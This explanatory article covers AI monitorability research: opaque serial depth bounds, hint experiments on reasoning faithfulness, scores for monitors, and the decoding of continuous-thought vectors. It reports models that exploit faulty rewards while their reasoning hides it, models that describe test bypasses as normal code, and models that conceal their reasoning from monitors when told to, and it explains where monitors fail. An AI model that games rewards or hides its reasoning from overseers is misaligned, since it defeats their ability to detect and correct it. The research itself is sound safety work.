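The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two additions would take one more round and the total would be 11. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so depth grows more slowly with a network's width than with its number of layers.

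### From Gemma 3 to other architectures

The same method gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Converting tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to scores at the end adds 48. For the longest text the model accepts, log₂ *T* is 15, so the total is

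22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Upper bound for *T* tokens | Upper bound for the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds just 8 to the bound for the smallest model.

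Depth can grow much faster in other architectures. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the vectors, *T* the number of tokens, and *K* the number of continuous thoughts, vectors that a model feeds back to itself in place of written tokens. The formulas omit constant factors and assume that nobody can read the vectors.

| Architecture | What it carries forward unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
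|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing from late layers back to early ones | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | A vector passed along the text from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | The final vector of each pass, as input to the next | *K* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with persistent vector memory | Vectors stored in one conversation and used in later ones | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

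If Gemma 3 1B reasoned in a thousand continuous thoughts, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a system has a persistent memory, each vector it stores can depend on earlier ones, so this chain of dependencies can keep growing for as long as the system is in use.

### Do mixtures of experts reduce depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bounds automatically. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways of shortening the Boolean circuit. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that has many perceptrons, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. This one has 91 billion weights and uses about 11 billion per token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixtures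 of experts probably have lower depth.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. If depth were proportional to the number of layers, a 28-layer Gemma would have a depth of about 6,600, so the difference in layers would account for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The calculations also assumed different text lengths, 512 and 128,000 tokens, but under the formula for Gemma 3 12B this changes the depth by only 128. Extra normalisation steps could explain much of the rest. They contribute 50 of the roughly 180 operations in each Gemma layer, and a simpler design might not have them.

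Engels and colleagues later ran the same program on Gemma 4 and got the opposite order. The mixture-of-experts model, with 26 billion weights, had a depth of 21,235, while the ordinary model, with 31 billion weights, had a depth of 13,750. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the experts. A developer who adds experts instead of layers will get a shallower model for the same number of weights, but only because it has fewer layers.

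### What a bound can show

Opaque serial depth limits what a model could work out without writing, but it doesn't measure what the model does. He and colleagues trained some of their small transformers to write down the combined turn only at intervals, so that each pass had to combine several turns. These models did no better than guessing, although a four-layer model could follow about 30 turns with no writing at all. They had enough depth but had not learned to use it in training. How much today's large models can do without writing also has to be tested.

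The Gemma figures are upper bounds, so they are better suited to ruling out hidden reasoning than to proving it. If every reasonable way of doing a calculation takes more than 4,490 dependent operations, Gemma 3 1B has to write some of it down. But a high bound doesn't show that a model can reason at length without writing its reasoning down. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with public weights. About 12,200 of its depth comes from a normalisation procedure that repeats simple arithmetic on 16 numbers. The procedure has no learned weights and is very unlikely to carry out hidden reasoning.

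Sheffield and colleagues also reduced the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without changing the model. They let a gate perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate can do work that takes several under the earlier rules, and they ran some normalisation steps in parallel with other calculations. Depths are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

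Low opaque serial depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning either. A diffusion model revises a whole draft at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose second reads "The answer is 7". Anyone can read both drafts and see that the model changed its answer, but not why, so the model has variable transparency without algorithmic transparency. An ordinary transformer's written reasoning often includes the argument as well as the results, because the model learned from arguments that people wrote, but opaque serial depth doesn't measure that difference.

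### Which states count as readable?

The figure depends most on which nodes someone marks as readable. Engels and colleagues find that DiffusionGemma has either 28.6 or 1.1 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, depending on whether the states between its steps count as readable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no exact definition of a readable node, but they suggest two ways to judge readability. One is to test whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about a computation from the node's contents. The other is to consider the training, since a state is likely to be readable if training pushed it directly towards human-written text, or text that people approve of, and other pressures were weak. If the training leaves doubt, researchers can replace the text with a paraphrase and see whether the model still performs well. A drop in performance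 suggests that the model relied on something other than the text's ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording may also have caused the drop.

Sheffield and colleagues turned the training criterion into fixed rules. A node counts as readable only if the model started by learning to imitate media that people understand, such as text, code or images. The node may produce only tokens that got their meaning at that stage or that have a plain function, such as marking the end of a text. Developers must not then have altered the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, or adjusted its weights by passing error signals back through the node as if it were an ordinary activation. Sheffield and colleagues also replaced the polynomial size limit with a ceiling of 10^26 gates.

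The two approaches agree that drafts made only of ordinary tokens are readable and that a persistent memory of unreadable vectors adds depth. They differ on several other kinds of state:

| State between steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning that has become garbled through heavy reinforcement learning | May stop being readable | Readable |
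| Weighted mixtures of token vectors | Readable | Not readable |
| Continuous thoughts | Readable if the vectors are still ordinary token vectors, probably not if training only made them useful | Not readable |
| Diffusion drafts made of vectors trained to imitate token vectors | Readable | Not readable |

To form a weighted mixture, a model averages the vectors of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the average on instead of choosing one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the result as readable because it is still made from tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues object that the model never saw such averages while learning from text. For a chain of a thousand mixtures, they count a thousand times the depth of one pass, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of only one pass.

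Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled reasoning as readable, so that a company can work out a planned model's depth before training it. They also worry that requiring legible reasoning would encourage companies to train models to write clean English that no longer reflects their reasoning. So a low depth under their rules doesn't show that anyone can read what the model writes. The fixed rules are more useful to a developer choosing what to build than to someone examining a finished model, who would do better to test its text directly, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest.

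Sheffield and colleagues also don't count text as readable if it is only a code for vectors. Otherwise, a developer could take a model that reasons in vectors, add a converter that turns each vector into text and back between steps, and make the system appear to reason in words.

Some designs that pass vectors along the text are shallower than the formula for recurrent networks suggests. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, usually processes tokens one after another, but an equivalent calculation can process them in parallel. The definition measures depth by the shallowest permitted Boolean circuit, so Sheffield and colleagues assign Mamba only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer.

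Under their rules, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they expect the depth of such models to double only every three or four years. Switching to continuous thoughts could multiply that depth a thousandfold at once. The two ways of counting gates differ by much less than that.

Outsiders can calculate depth only for published architectures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of either GPT-4 or Astra. In September 2026, Redwood Research, which employs most of the researchers behind the fixed rules, proposed that companies publicly explain how they identify architectures that allow much more latent reasoning, using opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. Companies would also state what test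 results would convince them that such an architecture doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

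## How closely does the written reasoning match the real reasoning?

Low opaque serial depth forces a model to write something down during a long calculation, but the text can still leave out what determined the answer. A model might write two pages of work on a tax question without mentioning that it took the figure from a forum post someone pasted into the conversation.

Researchers judge written reasoning by two standards. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text describes what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can use the available evidence to determine a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Text can be monitorable without being fully faithful. If the model writes "I'll copy the figure from the forum and make up a derivation", an observer can easily tell that it copied, even if the text gives a false account of why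 the model trusted the forum post. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies "monitorability" to a whole system, including its actions and outputs, but most of the research concerns written reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Nobody has a complete record of a model's real reasoning to compare with its written reasoning. Hint experiments avoid this problem by adding one known influence. The experimenter asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The experimenter then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

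*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, describes experiments of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one subtle version, the prompt began with several solved examples in which the right option was always A, and the models became more likely to choose A for the new question. Across 13 kinds of task, the hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

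Turpin and colleagues had asked ordinary chatbots to think step by step. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%.

These results show that written reasoning can leave out something that mattered, but the rest of the text may still be true. A model may be swayed by the professor and still work through the chemistry as described. The method also can't show for certain that the professor swayed the model in any single case. Models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, so some of those that switched to C would have done so anyway.

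A bigger limitation is that the model doesn't need to write about a hint to use it. A hint like "The answer is C" takes no working out, so it can affect the answer within a single forward pass. A low rate of mentions is therefore good evidence that the written reasoning leaves out small influences, but not that it leaves out long calculations.

### When the model needs the text

The 2025 paper *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is based on the distinction between reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have reached anyway and reasoning that carries out the calculation. When the researchers made an undesirable task hard enough to require written steps, a monitor could usually detect it from those steps. The monitor is a second model that reads the text for signs of trouble.

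METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar conclusion in August 2025. It repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model had to work out before it could use them. The professor's remark, for example, might be replaced by a formula that takes ten steps of arithmetic and gives the letter C. When the clues were this hard, the models' written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used them. METR argued that written reasoning can be incomplete and still contain enough for a developer to catch serious misbehaviour.

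The two sets of results agree, because models could easily use the hints in Turpin and Chen without writing out their reasoning, while the hints in Emmons and METR were harder to use this way. But the reassuring results hold only for tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models improve. A later model may need only one forward pass for a clue that a 2025 model had to work out in writing.

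### Scoring a monitor

Hint experiments count mentions of one kind of influence. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests in December 2025, and the company now uses it on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes how it works. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader that knows the truth marks the monitor's answer. The questions are of three types:

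- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests instead of solving the problem.

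The monitor has access to only the reasoning, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. Comparing its scores under the three conditions shows how much the reasoning adds to its performance.

A monitor's score should rise when it catches more bad cases, but flagging everything shouldn't earn a high score. The basic version multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheats and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run or none scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

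Intervention tests need a correction, because some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the formula. Suppose a model chooses C in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The share of C answers that the hint accounts for is

*R* = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 2/3

so a perfect monitor should flag only two-thirds of them. If the monitor flags half, its corrected detection rate is 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75. (The formula caps this rate at 1.) The score is then

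corrected detection rate × √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the share of hinted runs with other answers that the monitor leaves alone, and *b* is the share of runs without the hint that it leaves alone. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, the score is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71.

A low score can mean that the text is uninformative or that the monitor is bad at reading it. A high score can also mislead, because, as Yan and Hewitt point out, when the influence is a sentence in the prompt, a monitor can succeed by matching that sentence to a mention of it in the reasoning. The monitor can't do this for an undesirable habit that the model picked up in training, because the prompt has no sentence to match.

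### Habits learned in training

Yan and Hewitt therefore introduced the influence through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. If the reward is faulty, the model learns the behavior that the faulty reward favors. Yan and Hewitt trained three models with public weights on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. The prompts were identical, so only the training differed. The last two columns of the table give the lowest and highest results among the three models trained with the faulty reward.

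| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward favoured | Runs that exploited the fault | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Scores for two answers that people had rated equally | The answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

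On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs that exploited the fault. In the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Some coding models stopped reasoning almost entirely and wrote little more than "Output code". A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09. It did not raise the score on the judging task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

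The models were hard to monitor even when their answers did not contradict the prompt, so the contradiction was not the cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit, so that long answers no longer broke any instruction, the average score on the length task fell from 0.21 to 0.19.

Another of their experiments shows that reasoning can shape an answer in ways a reader would miss. They gave an untrained copy of each model the reasoning that a trained one had written, and had it write the answer. On the length task, some of that reasoning said openly that the answer should exceed the limit, and some listed many topics to cover without mentioning excess length. The untrained copies went over the limit about equally often with either kind. The list of topics did affect the answer's length, but a monitor looking for a plan to break the rule would have missed it because it looked like an ordinary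 outline.

None of the three tasks forced the models to write about the fault. A model can exceed a word limit or favour Gemini without writing out any reasoning, so these results fit with those of Emmons and METR. They are still worrying, because much of the behaviour developers would like to catch, such as flattery or a bias towards one company, is equally easy to do.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. After a first round of training, they had a language model compare high-reward and low-reward answers and guess what the reward favoured. They then trained the original model again, adding the guess to the prompt in half of the attempts, and taught it to produce the resulting reasoning without the guess. The monitor flagged 85% of the runs that exploited the fault, up from 18%. It also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, mostly on the judging task.

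Other kinds of training act directly on the written reasoning. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it does. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability.

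Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, which is zero if the reasoning doesn't help predict the output and grows the more it helps. The method needs no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had deliberately made less informative. But text can predict an output well without describing how the model reached it. In the length task, for example, the list of topics predicted a long answer but didn't explain why the model wrote one.

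### Better prediction, less writing

Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. They measured it indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and by its controllability, meaning how well it follows instructions about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters.

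Their measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. (A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20.) Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability.

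One plausible reason for the link with perplexity is that people often write down a result without the steps. To predict the next token after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication within a forward pass, and a model that predicts text better has presumably learned more such calculations.

Both measures are only indirect evidence of monitorability. A model may write out its steps even if it could solve the problem without them, and may never have a reason to use its ability to control its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues accept that the measures are imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The finding about perplexity is particularly awkward for developers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. It would be much easier for them to stop accidentally grading reasoning than to stop improving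 their models' predictions.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning under test

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially worse in this respect than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The decline appeared even in what OpenAI calls non-adversarial conditions, where testers do nothing to encourage the model to evade monitoring. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, OpenAI ran the tests of Guan and colleagues at several settings of reasoning effort, which determines how long a model tends to reason, and compared Astra and Sol at similar reasoning lengths. Averaged over all the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed with longer reasoning. A monitor that saw everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths, but one that saw only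 actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its written reasoning was more often very short or empty, and it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote more. OpenAI attributes the change to a reduced "propensity and necessity" to put reasoning into words, the two factors that Korbak and colleagues had distinguished a year earlier.

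Comparing texts of equal length makes the change look smaller than it would be in practice. Customers choose a level of effort rather than a number of tokens, and at medium effort Astra writes much less than Sol. When both were set to medium effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

Length does not fully explain the difference, because Astra stayed harder to monitor on two tests even when it wrote a lot. One of them, Patient Opinion, uses health questions to test whether a patient's opinion sways the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave reasons that looked independent of it. Turpin and colleagues had seen the same thing in GPT-3.5. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more about the influence from Astra.

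Sol and Astra also worded their reasoning differently in a test with impossible programming tasks. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra described the same sort of workaround as a normal way of organising the code. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with motivated reasoning, but does not take it as proof of deliberate obfuscation.

Measurement errors caused some of the differences between the models. On a test of whether a model got the user's consent before acting, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which action required consent. Sol scored lower on that test when the monitor saw only its actions, mostly because two runs confused the monitor. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single test because it appears across most of them and has an obvious cause, the shorter text.

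OpenAI also found that Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This control increased substantially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it had not been grading the reasoning to any significant extent. The increase went along with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing, but OpenAI had not found the cause.

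Models can also conceal their reasoning when told to. OpenAI found Astra better at this than Sol, although apparently not on tasks that it needs written reasoning to complete.

### How hard a problem can a model solve silently?

The value of that last qualification depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Researchers usually measure this by how long a person would need to solve the hardest problems that the model can answer immediately. The model itself takes seconds, so the time only indicates how difficult the problems are.

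Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 sets of questions from different fields. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019 for the best models.

AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI tested Astra before its release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in its account of the institute's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models that AISI had tested,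 the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's system card supports the general size of the jump. It cites AISI's tests as suggesting that the time may have grown about tenfold, and OpenAI's own tests showed a large increase in what Astra could do with its reasoning switched off. The increase extended to tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot move its working into the answer.

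At the pace Redwood Research measured, getting from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months. The comparison is rough, because one scale uses competition mathematics and the other a mixture of subjects, and models have long been better at some kinds of unwritten calculation than others. Both times are also estimates of how long people take. A model that recognises a type of problem may skip most of the steps a student would go through, so it may solve a 40-minute problem without a correspondingly long chain of silent reasoning.

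The number still matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's written reasoning. When a model could silently solve only problems that took a few minutes' work, any harmful plan that took longer to work out probably had to appear in the text. If the limit is now nearer to 40 minutes for some kinds of problem, a model might be able to work out many more such plans without writing them down. Nobody has shown that skill at competition mathematics carries over to this kind of planning, which may depend on different calculations, but a developer can't safely assume that it doesn't.

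### Did a new architecture cause the change?

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Later accounts of the report describe Astra as a looped transformer, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

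OpenAI has disclosed much less. Pachocki's statement that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is compatible with a looped design, since a short stack of layers used several times can have the same depth as a tall stack used once. OpenAI also says in the system card that it is quite confident architectural changes are not what made Astra better at controlling its reasoning. That leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes have that effect, but in their summary they don't attribute Astra's abilities to such a change.

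Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from Astra's behaviour. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compares models' perplexity with their ability to solve problems without written reasoning. If better pretraining explained Astra's results, Astra should lie near the trend line for earlier models. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post, puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above that line on one benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own line passes closer to Astra because OpenAI included Astra when fitting it.

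If those figures are right, something besides perplexity probably contributed. The standard deviation here measures how widely the earlier models scatter around the line, so a gap of 6.6 standard deviations can be a modest difference in ability if those models lie close to it. Looping would produce such a jump, but so might training on many problems with immediate answers, or a change in how perplexity relates to ability at perplexities lower than any earlier model had reached. Telling these causes apart would require comparing models that differ only in architecture, which researchers can do with small open models but not with Astra.

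The decline in Astra's monitorability is well established, since OpenAI measured and disclosed it against its own commercial interest. The claim that Astra has a looped architecture comes from a press report that OpenAI has not confirmed in detail, and the architecture's role in the decline is inferred from a trend line. Whatever the cause, the practical consequence for a monitor is much the same, because Astra writes down less of what it does.

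### Who gets to read the reasoning?

All of these tests used the full text of the models' reasoning, which many users never see. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead, and some products show no reasoning at all. A summary can omit or reword revealing sentences without the reader being able to tell. The monitorability scores in the system card therefore describe what OpenAI's monitors can detect with the full text, and a customer who sees only a summary will probably detect less.

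Even professional evaluators may be unable to read a model's original reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. At the second-highest effort setting, it found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. The natural comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, but Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5, for which the figure was 27.7%.

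Outsiders also can't easily repeat the measurements of how the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The tests require a model that answers with its reasoning switched off, and OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra in that form.

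## Can reasoning in continuous vectors be decoded?

A company can read its model's written reasoning even when it hides that reasoning from customers. But if the model reasons in continuous thoughts, which are vectors, there is no text for anyone to read. Several research groups have tried to turn these vectors into words and numbers. Most studied models trained with Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues published in 2025.

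### How Coconut and CODI work

Where an ordinary transformer would feed its chosen token into the next pass, Coconut feeds in the final-layer vector itself. If *e*ₜ is the input at position *t*, *x*ₜ the token there, *E* the table of token vectors and *h*ₜ₋₁ the final-layer vector at the previous position, then

*e*ₜ = *E*[*x*ₜ] if position *t* holds a token

*e*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ if position *t* holds a continuous thought

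CODI uses *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁) in place of *h*ₜ₋₁, where *g* is a small perceptron trained along with the rest of the model. In both methods, a special marker after the question starts the thoughts. The model then produces a fixed number of them, usually six, and a closing marker returns it to ordinary text for the answer. It can use both the question and the thoughts as it writes the answer.

Both methods learn from worked solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out every step. The next stage of training replaces the first written step with one or more thoughts, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Each later stage replaces another step, until only the answer is left as text. Nobody specifies what a thought should contain, so it comes to contain whatever helps the model predict the later text. CODI trains two versions together, one that writes out its steps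 and one that uses thoughts, and adjusts the second until its activations at one key token match those of the first.

### Does the model need its thoughts?

Decoding a thought reveals little about an answer that doesn't depend on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, therefore began by cutting the thoughts short. They applied both methods to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and to Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion, and trained each version separately on three sets of problems. Two sets contain logic puzzles with invented words. A typical puzzle states that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, along with dozens of irrelevant statements. The model has to conclude that Tom is a zhorpus. The third set contains school arithmetic problems.

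The researchers inserted the closing marker early to force each model to answer after zero to five thoughts. On the logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no thoughts. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 models needed on average 69% (Coconut) and 54% (CODI) of their thoughts before their answers stopped changing, and the Llama models needed 23% (Coconut) and 38% (CODI). Models that wrote out their arithmetic needed more than 90% of the text.

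The logic result was a problem for Coconut because its strongest results had been on such puzzles. On the harder set, ProsQA, the GPT-2 version scored 98.0%, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues had suggested that a thought can represent several paths at once, which lets the model search them in parallel. To separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after writing out steps, or after using thoughts. The GPT-2 Coconut model trained this way scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without thoughts, so the advantage had probably come from the training.

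Another test replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which kept the number of steps but removed anything specific to the problem. Accuracy fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 percentage points on arithmetic but changed by at most 0.2 points on the logic puzzles. The thoughts therefore carry problem-specific information that these models use for arithmetic.

Other training might have made the thoughts unnecessary there too. On arithmetic, the Coconut models that could answer in all three ways did about as well when they answered immediately as when they used thoughts (22.4% against 22.1% for GPT-2, and 29.2% against 30.1% for Llama). A model may depend on its thoughts partly because it never learned to answer without them.

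### A crossword and a sudoku

To read the thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used vocabulary projection and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. One of their problems concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spends on them. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, and its vectors gave these readings:

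| Vector | Relevant tokens and their rank | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3 (second), 10 (third) | The numbers for the crosswords |
| Thought 2 | 30 (first) | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Thought 3 | "plus" (tenth) | Unclear |
| Thought 4 | 5 (second), 8 (third) | The numbers for the sudokus |
| Thought 5 | 40 (first) | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Thought 6 | 30 (second) | The crossword total again |
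| Vector after thought 6 | 70 (first) | 30 + 40 = 70 |

A reader who knows the solution can find all of it here, but one who doesn't would have to guess that 3 and 10 should be multiplied and ignore other readings, such as the 20 and the 300 in the second thought. The projections of these models' thoughts rarely contain operators, so "plus" may not be the sign that joins 30 and 40.

People reading tables like this by eye can easily see what they hope to find, so the researchers wrote a program that searches for a known solution backwards. For Carmen's problem, it starts at 70, looks for 30 and 40 in earlier vectors, and then for the numbers that produce them. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found the standard solution for 54% of the correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised the figure to 65%, and letting the program take numbers from the question instead of the thoughts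 raised it to 93%.

The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the most generous rule, but only 8% to 17% if every number had to appear in the thoughts. The thoughts mostly held the results of steps without the numbers that went into them. The headline range of 65% to 93% therefore means that the intermediate results were usually readable and the rest of the calculation could come from the question.

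Chance can't explain the matches. When the program looked for five solutions taken from other problems of the same length, it found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. The program found longer solutions much less often. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found 99% of two-step solutions and 38% of five-step ones, and for the GPT-2 CODI model, it found 85% and 20%.

When the model answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, usually along with a stronger wrong one. In one problem, Bailey receives an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so the starting amount must have been $60. The model answered 140. Its thoughts contained the $40 of allowance, followed by 140 near the top of the readings and 60 further down. The readings, unlike the answer alone, suggest that the model added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting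 it.

### Checking a solution nobody supplied

A monitor would not usually have the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised a method that proposes steps and tests them by editing the question. In one example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the answer is ten times their total. The top number in the third vector was 17. Their program found two ways to make 17 from the numbers available, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

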